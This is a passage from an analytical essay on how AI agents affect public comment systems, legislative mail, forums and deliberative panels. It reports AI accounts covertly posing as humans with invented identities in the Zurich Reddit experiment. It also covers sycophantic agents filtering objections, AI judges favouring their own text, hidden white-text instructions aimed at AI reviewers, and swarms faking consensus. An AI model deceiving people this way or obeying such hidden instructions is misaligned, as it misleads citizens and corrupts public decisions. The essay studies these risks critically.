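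The team acknowledges that its method can't support a causal estimate. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The attributions to AI are also weaker evidence than they look, because officials may be judging by the style of the text, which is often a poor guide, and a government that wants to discourage requests has a reason to blame AI for them. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. The scan probably missed some cases, though, because AI leaves hardly any trace in a short online form.

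Schmitz and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI-generated communications will cause an acute collapse in public services, and they describe the strain so far as modest compared with earlier mass comment campaigns. They see the greatest near-term risk in courts and tax offices, where a successful claim is worth money and the difficulty of filing used to limit the number of claims. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* gave a more alarming account of the research, reporting that public authorities would soon run out of capacity unless they acted quickly.

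### Consultations and a go-kart track

Three of the 84 cases are public consultations that received more responses and more complex ones. They concern local plans in the UK, environmental impact assessments in Germany, and Japan's national energy plan.

The UK response included AI tools that analyse sentiment across large numbers of comments. English councils consult twice on a local plan, which sets out where new homes can go. Sentiment is useful at the first stage, when a council wants to know what residents would like. At the second, comments are supposed to address whether the finished draft meets legal and technical tests, so a tool's finding that 70% of comments are negative is of almost no use to the planning inspector.

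German and Japanese authorities dismissed responses in batches, and Japanese authorities also blocked submissions by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Treating responses as a batch is fair if they all make the same argument, because one answer covers them all. But if officials batch responses because they look AI-written, any different objection among them goes unanswered. Blocking an address can shut out a whole university dormitory that shares one connection, and a determined campaign can rent thousands of addresses. Schmitz and colleagues say these measures appear effective, but they didn't measure the results.

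A dispute in Sydney is harder to classify. According to Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back*, the city refused to extend approval for a go-kart track in a multi-storey car park because the area would soon need the 298 spaces it occupied. The operator asked for a review and appealed for support on social media. *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, an article by RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new methods of collective decision-making, reports that supporters "aided by AI" made 3,682 submissions. The operator said they totalled 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read.

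The average submission was therefore about 94 words long, shorter than people expect from a chatbot. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, one person could read all of them in about 24 hours of reading, or three working days. The operator's 45 days would allow about six minutes for each submission, which makes sense only if staff also had to log and assess it.

RadicalxChange gives the city's previous record as 800 submissions, but a petition organiser's update, *Council mtg re Maccas Wed 15 Oct 5pm*, reported more than 1,400 on an earlier application for a 24-hour McDonald's. The track had drawn more than 500,000 visitors since 2021, and fewer than one in a hundred of them needed to write to produce this surge. A popular business with a social media following might have managed that without AI, so the surge is a doubtful example of agentic flooding, even if AI helped many of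 the track's supporters write.

### Where numbers count

The number of submissions had little bearing on the question in Sydney. Under New South Wales law, elected councillors must leave most such decisions to professional planners, and City of Sydney's *Section 8.2 Review of Determination* (2026) lists the review for the Local Planning Panel. The dispute was about whether the car park would be full. One submission with parking data might settle that, however many people write in to say they enjoy go-karts. The operator cited transport data suggesting that the car park had filled only a handful of times across 84 major events.

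A representative's office has more reason than a federal agency to count messages, because the people who write can also vote. US agencies must answer significant points, and the main statute on rulemaking doesn't require them to consider the number of comments, as Marcum and Paine note in *How Many Comments is a Lot* (2026). The public often expects the number to matter. The description of the Federalist Society's panel discussion *public input in agency rulemaking* contrasts people who treat commenting as a vote with regulators who value comments only for technical information.

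An agency can answer 9,000 copies of an argument with one response, but a social court that receives 9,000 claims has to decide each person's benefits. Grouping similar claims might speed up the reading, but the court still owes each claimant a ruling, so a surge that is a minor inconvenience for an agency can cause a serious backlog in a court.

### The count on regulations.gov

The number of comments also affects how the public sees a proposed rule. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, analysed those published on regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–07 to 279,000 in 2008–15 and 1.52 million in 2016–25. The first increase, and probably much of the second, came before chatbots. A small number of dockets, the files for individual rules, drew huge responses, and dockets with thousands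 of comments, once rare, became more common. The rise was not due to agencies opening more dockets.

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the number of comments displayed on Regulations.gov. The comment form let people who attached a file enter how many persons or entities it represented. They could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the total (Marcum and Haddad 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). When Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day.

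The flaw mattered because reporters use the count to measure public interest. Several cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules. The site showed 496,606 received but only 164,654 posted. Agencies don't publish every comment, so the posted number is a minimum, but it is probably much closer to the truth. A maintenance order for one Airbus model showed 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that someone inflated that figure, but they couldn't think of another explanation.

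A large gap between the comments received and those posted can also have a harmless explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which probably explains most of the difference between the 121,798 comments it received on a water rule and the 2,095 it posted. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026 and relabelled the count six days later. It did not correct the old totals, so a researcher comparing rules by their displayed counts could still mistake a number someone typed into the form for evidence of a popular movement.

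### Discouraging messages or reading more of them

A public body that receives too many messages can add friction, which makes messages harder to send, or build the capacity to deal with them. Governments explicitly responded to flooding in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They added friction in 17%, introduced AI tools in 25% and made small changes to the service's design in 15%.

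| Response | What it relieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each submission | Number of requests | Deters people with little money |
| Cap on submissions per person | Number of requests | Requires a check on identity |
| Length limit | Complexity of requests | Can exclude detailed evidence |
| Closing the online channel | Both | Excludes people who can't attend or write on paper |
| More staff | Both | Expensive and slow to arrange |
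| AI sorting | Both | Can lose a point without anyone noticing |
| Redesigned consultation | Both | Can take years and new legislation |

Friction, such as a fee, is popular because an office can introduce it in the middle of a surge, but it often deters the wrong people. The 2017 broadband campaign spent about 50 cents on each fake comment. A 50-cent fee would have doubled that cost, and a large industry could still have paid it. A $5 fee would be a much stronger deterrent, but a tenant who expects less than a cent of value from her letter would be among the first to give up. Friction restores some of the effort that made letters informative, but it also restores the old advantage of people who have time and money.

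Offices may also have to keep increasing the friction. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, are no longer reliable because AI can solve them. And friction undoes the help that agents give people who find official procedures difficult.

Reading more messages takes a lot of staff time if people do all the reading. In the earlier example, the office received 45,000 letters once both sides had agents. At three minutes each, they would take one aide 2,250 hours, or more than a working year. Agents can also add to the reading by making text easier to write. RadicalxChange reports that requests to the office that drafts legislation for the US House rose 72% in the first sixty days of the current Congress. The office's attorneys say they now spend longer cleaning up AI-drafted text than they would spend writing it themselves.

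Redesigning comment forms can reduce how much staff have to read. A housing agency that wants to know how an exemption affects tenants could ask for the age of the building, the last two rents and what happened when the rent went up, each in its own box. A computer can tabulate the first two answers, so staff only have to read the third. But a form only collects answers to the questions its designers thought to ask. The agency would still need an open box for tenants who notice problems it hadn't foreseen, and that box would still receive more text than staff could read.

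RadicalxChange proposes a trial in which five to ten volunteer House offices from both parties would use AI to sort messages. The trial would measure the staff hours saved and the accuracy of the summaries. The group works with members of parliament in Australia on similar tools, so it is not a neutral judge, but the trial is a good idea. Its success would depend on three steps that such tools can combine.

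### Sorting ten thousand letters

The simplest step is to group duplicates. A program can list every run of five consecutive words in each letter, then measure how similar two letters are by dividing the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. A 200-word letter contains 196 such runs. If a tenant replaces a fifteen-word sentence in the middle of her union's letter with another of the same length, she changes 19 of them. The two versions then share 177 of 215 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.82, so the program can safely group them.

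This idea is old and has some legal backing. In 2011 the Administrative Conference of the United States considered recommending that agencies use software to organise comments, according to Nextgov's *Conference to advise agencies on e-rulemaking* (2011). Texifter, a company that sells text-analysis software, quotes the conference's view that agencies must consider every comment but don't need a person to read each one when many are identical or nearly identical.

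Agents make that advice harder to apply. If an agent rewrites the union's letter separately for each of 9,000 members, the versions may share almost no five-word runs, although they all make the same argument. The conference could usefully say whether such letters still count as "nearly identical". Marcum and Paine mention that in October 2026 it asked for information on how agencies process public comments.

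Clustering groups the rewritten letters by meaning. A language model converts each letter into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that letters with similar content get similar lists. A second program then puts letters with similar embeddings into clusters. "My building is too new to qualify" and "the cap doesn't cover places built after 2012" would have similar embeddings, though they share almost no words.

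The results depend on how finely the program divides the letters. With two clusters, the office learns that some people support the rent cap and others don't. With fifty, it might find a small group of tenants who want landlords to disclose when a building's exemption ends. A letter can also make several points, so splitting letters into separate claims before clustering them usually works better. Either way, the size of each cluster reflects how many letters arrived, so a campaign can still make its own cluster the biggest.

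Bridging methods try to remove that advantage by favouring positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Polis, an open-source program used by the Taiwanese project vTaiwan, asks participants to vote on short statements written by other participants. It groups people who vote alike, then scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, with a small correction for groups that have cast few votes.

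Imagine that 9,000 tenants and 1,000 landlords vote on two proposals, and that the program sorts them neatly into those two groups.

| Proposal | Tenants who agree | Landlords who agree | Everyone who agrees | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the exemption | 95% | 5% | 86% | 0.05 |
| Make landlords disclose when it ends | 80% | 70% | 79% | 0.56 |

Removal wins a simple count, but disclosure wins easily under the bridging method. If the tenants' union recruits 9,000 more tenants with the same views, support for removal rises to 90% of voters, but removal's bridging score doesn't change.

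### Whether volume buys nothing

This is the basis for RadicalxChange's claim that with such methods "volume buys nothing". The claim is correct for a campaign that only adds people to its own side, but a campaign can also add people to the other side.

Suppose a supporter of removal creates 600 fake landlords. They back removal and oppose disclosure, but otherwise vote as landlords usually do, a pattern that an agent could learn from published results. Landlord support for removal rises from 5% to 41%, while support for disclosure falls from 70% to 44%. Removal now scores 0.39 and disclosure 0.35, reversing a result that 9,000 real tenants couldn't change. Volume still increases influence under a bridging method, and the smallest group takes the fewest fake participants to sway.

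RadicalxChange anticipates this attack and relies on checking where submissions come from to stop it. Such checks should catch invented landlords, but they would not catch 600 real tenants whom an organiser had coached to vote like landlords, because each is a real constituent casting one vote. The group also argues that a flood of messages with genuinely varied perspectives would be more useful input. That is true, but the office would have to distinguish those messages from a well-made imitation.

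Ordinary letters pose a more basic problem, because they contain no votes. The tenant's letter supports removing the exemption but doesn't mention the disclosure rule that a landlord proposed in another letter. To calculate a bridging score, the office would have to ask both of them to vote on each other's proposals, which would turn correspondence into a different kind of consultation. Otherwise a model would have to guess their views. Those guesses might be good on average, but they would attribute to people opinions they never expressed.

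A high bridging score also doesn't make a proposal important or fair. RadicalxChange hopes the method will keep large campaigns from hiding minority positions, and clustering can do that by showing that those positions exist. But the score works against a minority whose demand would burden everyone else. Tenants in newer buildings may have the strongest complaint about the rent bill, but their proposal would rank near the bottom because landlords oppose it and tenants in older buildings may not care. An office that read only the highest-scoring proposals would mostly see ones that people could already agree on.

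Sorting can also lose a rare but decisive point. Suppose one comment out of 10,000 shows that the housing agency counted 400 buildings twice when it estimated a rule's effects. Many clustering programs would label that comment as noise because no other comment resembles it. Yet it could be the most valuable comment in the docket, and in the US a court may send a rule back if the agency ignored a significant objection.

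Suppose a program recognises a given point in a given letter 95% of the time. It will almost certainly catch a point at least once if 100 people make it, but it will miss a point made by only one person one time in twenty. If the docket contains 40 points that were each made by only one person, the chance of missing at least one is 87%, provided the misses are independent. An overall accuracy of 95% can therefore be inadequate for notice and comment, even if it looks excellent in a test.

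Staff can reduce this risk by skimming a few letters from each large cluster, which a summary would emphasize, and reading every letter that fits in none. If 9,000 of 10,000 letters fall into clear groups, reading the other 1,000 would take one person about 50 hours. A sponsor could still hide an awkward objection among thousands of generated eccentric letters, but the office would at least know how many letters it had left unread.

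### When agents write and agents read

Soon agents may routinely both write letters to legislators and summarize them for the office. The tenant gives her agent four sentences, with three reasons for removing the exemption and the story of her sister's eviction, and the agent expands them into a page. At the capitol, another agent reduces the page to one row of a spreadsheet. Her original sentences would have served the office better, and the first agent may have expanded them only because letters have traditionally been about a page long.

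As with an aide's spreadsheet, the row would almost certainly record her opinion. It would include her reasons only if the office's agent had a field for them, and it might record her story only as "personal experience".

The reading agent may also treat some letters better than others. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models acting as judges tended to rate their own writing above other text. If that holds for current models, a letter could fare better because its writer and the office use the same company's AI. People could also hide instructions to the agent in a public comment, for example in white type. In 2025 Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them.

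AI also raises a legal question for federal agencies. Former officials warn that courts may overturn actions that involved AI in rulemaking, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports a related concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. An official who relied on a summary may struggle to show that anyone considered an objection the summary left out.

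Deliberative theorists would object even if every reason reached the spreadsheet intact, because a program that files an argument correctly still can't be persuaded by it. Somebody with influence over the decision has to encounter the argument. That person doesn't need to read all 10,000 letters, and in most offices nobody ever did. A short list of well-chosen reasons, with a few complete letters attached, would give the representative a chance to change her mind.

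The tenant also needs a way to find out what happened to her point. With notice and comment, she or her agent can search the agency's published response for it. A representative's office has no similar duty to respond, but it could easily send her the row its agent wrote. If the row reads "supports rent cap", she will know that her point about newer buildings was left out, and she can write back.

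## Agents that argue in public discussion

The tenant addressed her letter to someone with a vote on the rent bill. Her assistant posted eleven replies on the neighbourhood forum to other residents, who have no vote on the bill and no obligation to answer her. Such discussion affects a law only indirectly, by shaping what people think and later tell someone with power.

### What citizens get from arguing

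Informal argument tests reasons, because a claim that has withstood hostile replies is more reliable than one nobody has challenged. It also shows people what others think and how they came to think it, and it can change minds on either side. Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) links informal argument to Mansbridge's idea of everyday talk, in which people lower their defences and bring in their own experiences.

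Suppose a landlord says on the forum that he couldn't replace a boiler under the rent cap, and a tenant's assistant replies that the bill allows a larger increase after major repairs, citing the section. The reply tests his reason about as well as a neighbour could, and anyone following the thread benefits. But readers will also conclude that a resident considered the boiler problem and wasn't persuaded by it, when she hasn't seen it. The assistant might convince the landlord, but he can't convince the tenant, even if he has the better argument, because it doesn't reach her.

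If the landlord also uses an agent, the two agents can still test each other's reasons, perhaps very thoroughly. But the landlord, the tenant and their neighbours can't learn anything from the exchange until someone reads it, however polite and well sourced the replies are.

### The partnership argument

Some philosophers conclude that an agent can't be a full partner in democratic discussion, however well it argues. The argument has four premises.

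1. Partners in democratic discussion answer for what they say.
2. They can change their minds when others give them reasons.
3. They live under the law that results.
4. An AI agent does none of these things.

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) uses Habermas's theory of communication to defend much of this. In that theory, a person making a serious statement claims that it is true, appropriate under shared norms, and sincere, and listeners can challenge each claim. Monti argues that a chatbot has no basis for meeting such challenges because it has no experience of the world, no place in the relationships that norms govern, and no inner states that would make it sincere or insincere. The third premise fits Habermas's principle that a norm is valid only if everyone could approve it as a participant in discussion. "Everyone" is usually taken to mean the people the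 norm affects, and a rent law doesn't affect an AI agent.

The premises are harder to apply to an agent that reports back. For example, each evening the assistant might show the tenant the best replies it has received and ask whether she still wants to make the same case.

On the first premise, a person who asserts something commits herself to backing it up, and her listeners can hold her to that. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a chatbot's assertions leave a gap in this responsibility, and that treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy can't close it. This seems right for the nine replies that the tenant never read. If one of them misstates the number of exempt buildings, she can apologise, but she can't explain why she believed it, because she never did. The argument seems too strong for a reply that she has read and adopted, as a minister adopts a speech written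 by an aide. An intermediate case is a tenant who approved all eleven replies at a glance. *Unowned Reasons*, a thesis that argues that generative AI endangers democracy through lost answerability rather than inaccuracy, calls this "answerability theater", where the content still carries a signature but nobody behind it can defend what it says.

On the second premise, an agent can write "good point, I concede", but this is poor evidence of what the tenant would concede. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested models on arguments from a Reddit debating forum and found that the models update their beliefs in systematically different ways from people. An agent that reports back can at least tell the tenant about the boiler problem, and she may decide that small landlords deserve an exception. Whether she gets the chance to change her mind then depends on which objections the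 agent passes on, and a sycophantic agent might pass on only the weakest.

Many human participants never change their minds either, and nobody thinks that a stubborn landlord has lost his place in the discussion. He keeps it partly because he will have to live under the rent cap, so the third premise seems to matter more than the second. Its importance is easy to overstate, however. Living under a law gives a person a claim to have her agreement sought, but other people can also have reasons worth hearing. A tenant in another state, for example, can usefully describe what happened when her city capped rents.

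The argument therefore shows that an agent shouldn't be treated as a partner in its own right, but it doesn't rule out a citizen taking part through one. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) similarly distinguishes democratic functions that language models cannot serve, even in principle, from those they can. Whether the tenant is taking part depends on how much of the exchange reaches her, which that week was two of the eleven replies.

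### A good reason, whoever gives it

The opposing view is that a reason's quality doesn't depend on who states it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) wrote that an argument's effect is "based on the words that were written, not the source of them", and that everyone on the forum used a pseudonym anyway.

Arguments that readers can check for themselves should be judged on their merits, even when software makes them. If an agent points out that the fifteen years in a bill's exemption count back from the present, anyone can open the bill and confirm it. Ignoring the point because it came from software would only hurt the tenants affected by the bill. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports that people may find an argument more credible from an AI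 when they would ignore it from a person.

The view fails for testimony. "My rent went up by a third and my son had to change schools" is evidence only if it happened to somebody, and an agent can invent such a story in seconds. This is a large exception, because deliberative theorists now count stories as well as arguments. Another reader of the same article replied that they change their mind online only when they sense a real person, and would become "unpersuadable" if AI text were everywhere. The reader added that an AI's account of life as a single Black parent might be a remix of stereotypes.

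Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, reasonably suggests that AI text can help people understand one another, but that those who build, use and spread it share a responsibility to disclose it and check its claims. The researchers in the best-known field test of AI argument did not disclose that they were using AI.

### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply shifts their view, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that passed as human.

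*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes how the team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. The third condition used a model trained on past replies that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. The team says a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

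| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on winning replies | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because posts were randomly assigned to different types of AI reply, but not to AI or human replies. The human baseline includes all direct replies, even hasty ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the result rests on roughly 70 deltas. Still, the personalised replies ranked in the 98th percentile among the forum's most successful regular users, which is hard to explain by a low baseline alone.

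Deltas are also an odd measure of persuasion. The forum expects people to award them, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a month later.

Reddit later let the moderators release the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. In 43%, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources. In earlier research on the same forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to label the comments, with human checks on samples, and had no human comments from the same threads for comparison, but the differences from the earlier research are very large.

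The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The experiment therefore can't show whether a good reason persuades people regardless of who gives it, because users may have awarded deltas for the arguments, the invented identities, or both.

The team told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. According to Retraction Watch, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first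 declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal. After Reddit's top lawyer threatened legal action, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

One complaint was the lack of consent. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, raised another that applies to any covert agent. She asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators making a similar point, that people "do not come here to discuss their views with AI". The team reported that no user had raised the suspicion that an AI wrote the comments, which makes things worse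 for the forum because it means users had no way to protect themselves.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Larger experiments with consenting participants help explain why AI arguments persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no such conversation.

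A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible. This was the largest effect among eight strategies, which also included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points more than a 200-word written message did, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point. The Zurich experiment also found almost no difference between personalised and generic replies, so the common fear that AI will sway voters by tailoring arguments to each of them has little support so far.

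The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, but the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce the least accurate ones. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all the conversations, models made an average of 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one per conversation, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, they made an average of 22.1, of which nearly 30%, or six or seven per conversation, were inaccurate.

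The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A more accurate model might therefore persuade just as well, which would be good for the epistemic function. On a forum, though, the number of claims is itself a problem. If checking a claim takes three minutes, a neighbour would need more than an hour to check 22, and the agent could post another 22 in that time.

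These effects come from paid participants who gave the conversation their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would sustain a long, fact-heavy political conversation with a chatbot in ordinary life. In the eight-week field experiment on American voters, covert AI persuasion barely changed their views, which suggests that this doubt is justified. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* likewise predicts that AI will affect politics mostly by making content cheaper to produce and people easier to monitor.

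### What has happened on political forums

The most detailed field evidence is about people who draft comments with AI, and little of it covers agents that post by themselves. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average change was enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their own side. But the comments became much less toxic.

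Sycophancy probably explains the first change. Comments that showed signs of AI help tended to move towards the position of the post they answered. This softened disagreement in replies to opponents but reinforced the ally's view in replies to allies, and the second effect was stronger. The polarisation was concentrated among occasional users, whose comments also showed the most signs of AI.

If AI-assisted replies echo the posts they respond to, they do less to test the reasons people give. AI help does make comments more civil, but a polite comment may still not answer the other person's point.

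Wang and colleagues did not know which comments AI had helped to write, however, so they inferred it from features such as length and predictable wording, which some careful human writers share. They measured ideology by matching phrases to those that each party used in Congress. If chatbots write more like politicians than Reddit users do, comments could score as more partisan without any change in opinion. The team ruled out several other explanations, such as the 2022 midterm elections, but this one is harder to exclude.

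On X, users can call the platform's chatbot, Grok, into a public thread, where it replies from its own account, so everybody knows that the speaker is an AI. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that Grok's posts received 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same conversation, but only 8% fewer likes. People may have got the answer they wanted, or they may see little point in arguing with software.

AI agents post political material by themselves on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Political Propaganda on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) classified 42% of the site's political content as propaganda, which made up only 1% of all posts. Those discussions included no citizens to persuade, so the figure is better evidence of what agents produce than of any effect on public opinion.

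### Many accounts, one person

One person can also use agents to appear to be many people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call a coordinated set of such agents a malicious swarm. The agents keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

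The main danger they describe is false consensus. Suppose 40 residents discuss the rent bill on the forum, 28 in favour and 12 against. One opponent then adds 30 accounts, each with its own history and style. The forum now appears to have 70 participants, 42 of whom (60%) oppose the bill. People take cues from what their neighbours seem to think, so some supporters may go quiet or change their minds. It would be reasonable for them to give weight to the independent judgments of 42 people, but the 42 opposing accounts belong to only 12.

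The article forecasts risks and presents the harms as conditional. It doesn't measure a swarm's effect on anyone. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a modelling study in which agents coordinated without human direction, and one of its researchers says this is "already technically possible". The study is evidence of what agents can do, but not of whether people would believe them.

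Past experience should make forecasters cautious. Schroeder and colleagues note that during the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could overcome the limits of human-run campaigns. AI would certainly reduce the labour, but a swarm of agents would still have to reach people who weren't already convinced. A neighbourhood forum with 40 regulars may be more vulnerable than a national platform, because 30 new participants would be hard to ignore there.

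Swarms of AI-run accounts could do damage even without persuading anyone. Once residents know that such accounts exist, a landlord can dismiss a real tenant as a bot, and she can't easily prove him wrong. Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious coordination between accounts instead of judging what they say. With this approach, nobody has to decide which posts are true, but it could also flag a real tenants' campaign, which produces similar bursts of posts.

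### Three cases on the neighbourhood forum

The harm an agent does on the forum depends largely on what other residents wrongly believe about it.

| Case | What readers are likely to believe | Function most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled agent posts for a named tenant | Correctly, that software is arguing for her | Ethical, if she never sees the replies |
| An unlabelled agent posts under her name | That she is reading and answering | Ethical |
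| One person runs thirty accounts | That thirty residents agree | Democratic and epistemic |

The labelled agent does the least harm and may do some good. Schroeder and colleagues accept that openly disclosed tools could help people who lack time or fluency in the language take part, which would serve the democratic function. The landlord knows he is dealing with an agent and can decide how much effort to spend on it. But the agent may answer his point about the boiler without the tenant ever seeing it, in which case the landlord has not been heard.

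The tenant's actual assistant did not label its posts as AI-written. Everything it posted may have been true, and she does hold the position it defended, but it wronged the landlord, who might have spent twenty minutes on a thoughtful reply believing that a neighbour would read it. If the agent also invented an experience for her, it harmed the epistemic function too, because other residents may have treated the story as evidence about local rents.

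A resident who runs thirty accounts has thirty times the presence of anyone else, so residents no longer take part on equal terms, even if every argument is sound. The accounts also mislead everyone about local opinion. Using other residents' names without permission would add forgery. A patient person could run the accounts without AI. Agents mainly reduce the work, so somebody might bother to do it even for a neighbourhood forum.

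### Disclosure rules and labels

California's bot law, in force since 2019, covers little of this. It does not apply to arguing about a bill before a legislature or commenting to an air board, and operators who clearly disclose their bots are not liable under it. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, not made by a person, so an agent that posts now and then through the tenant's own account would probably not count as one.

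Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, including text. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies with systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, but did not propose delaying the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

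If the forum were in Europe, a landlords' association that posted AI-generated text there would have to disclose it or have someone review it and take responsibility. The tenant would have no such duty, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. The company that makes her assistant must design it to tell people they are interacting with an AI, but it is unclear how far this extends to neighbours who encounter the assistant only through her account. Neither law deals well with the thirty accounts, because each could carry an accurate AI label without readers knowing that they all belonged to one person.

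Labels can also put the people who use them at a disadvantage. They can make a text seem less accurate, though not less persuasive, and the case of Grok suggests that they may also reduce replies. An honest tenant who labels her agent might therefore lose part of her audience to an opponent who doesn't label his. If most honest users label their agents, readers may also start to assume that a person wrote every unlabeled post, which would help anyone who hides their use of an agent.

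Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules are not enough and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems build credibility. Their conclusion is reasonable for large platforms, but it understates the value of disclosure. With an AI label on the Zurich accounts, people would have known before replying that the rape victim and trauma counsellor were invented, whereas a later audit would have come too late for them.

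On a small forum, a label could also include more than "AI". The tenant's might read "Posted by an assistant for a tenant on this street, who reads the replies on Sunday". The landlord would then know that the tenant will read his point about the boiler, and that he has until Sunday to make it well.

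## Agents that deliberate in a citizen's absence

The tenant is still taking part in the forum's discussion, if slowly, as long as she reads the replies on Sunday. Other agents take part in whole discussions that their users never see. Suppose the housing committee invites everyone in the district to a two-week online panel on the rent bill. The tenant works evenings, so she sends her assistant and forgets about the panel until it is over.

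An AI representative takes part in a collective discussion for a person who is absent, whereas an AI mediator helps people who are present reach a decision together. The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested in Britain. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, the software drafts a group statement, the members criticise the draft, and the software revises it. People preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, but they still had to read the drafts and write the opinions and critiques themselves.

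Someone in a mediated discussion can hear a good argument and change her mind before the group decides. If an agent attends for her, she can do this only when the agent tells her about the argument in time. If the assistant sent the tenant the panel's draft every evening and passed on her comments, she would be partly present, like a committee member who takes part by letter.

### Instructions, judgement and guesses

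Political theorists have long disagreed about how closely representatives should follow their constituents' wishes. A delegate carries out constituents' instructions, while a trustee uses independent judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament that he would betray them if he sacrificed his judgement to their opinion. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* notes that Burke and James Madison also expected representation to improve government, because a deliberating body could refine what the public wanted.

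Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that each side is partly right. To represent people is to make them present in some sense when they are literally absent. A politician who constantly ignored their wishes would not be representing them, and neither would one who could never act independently. In Pitkin's view, a representative may depart from what people want but then owes them a good explanation.

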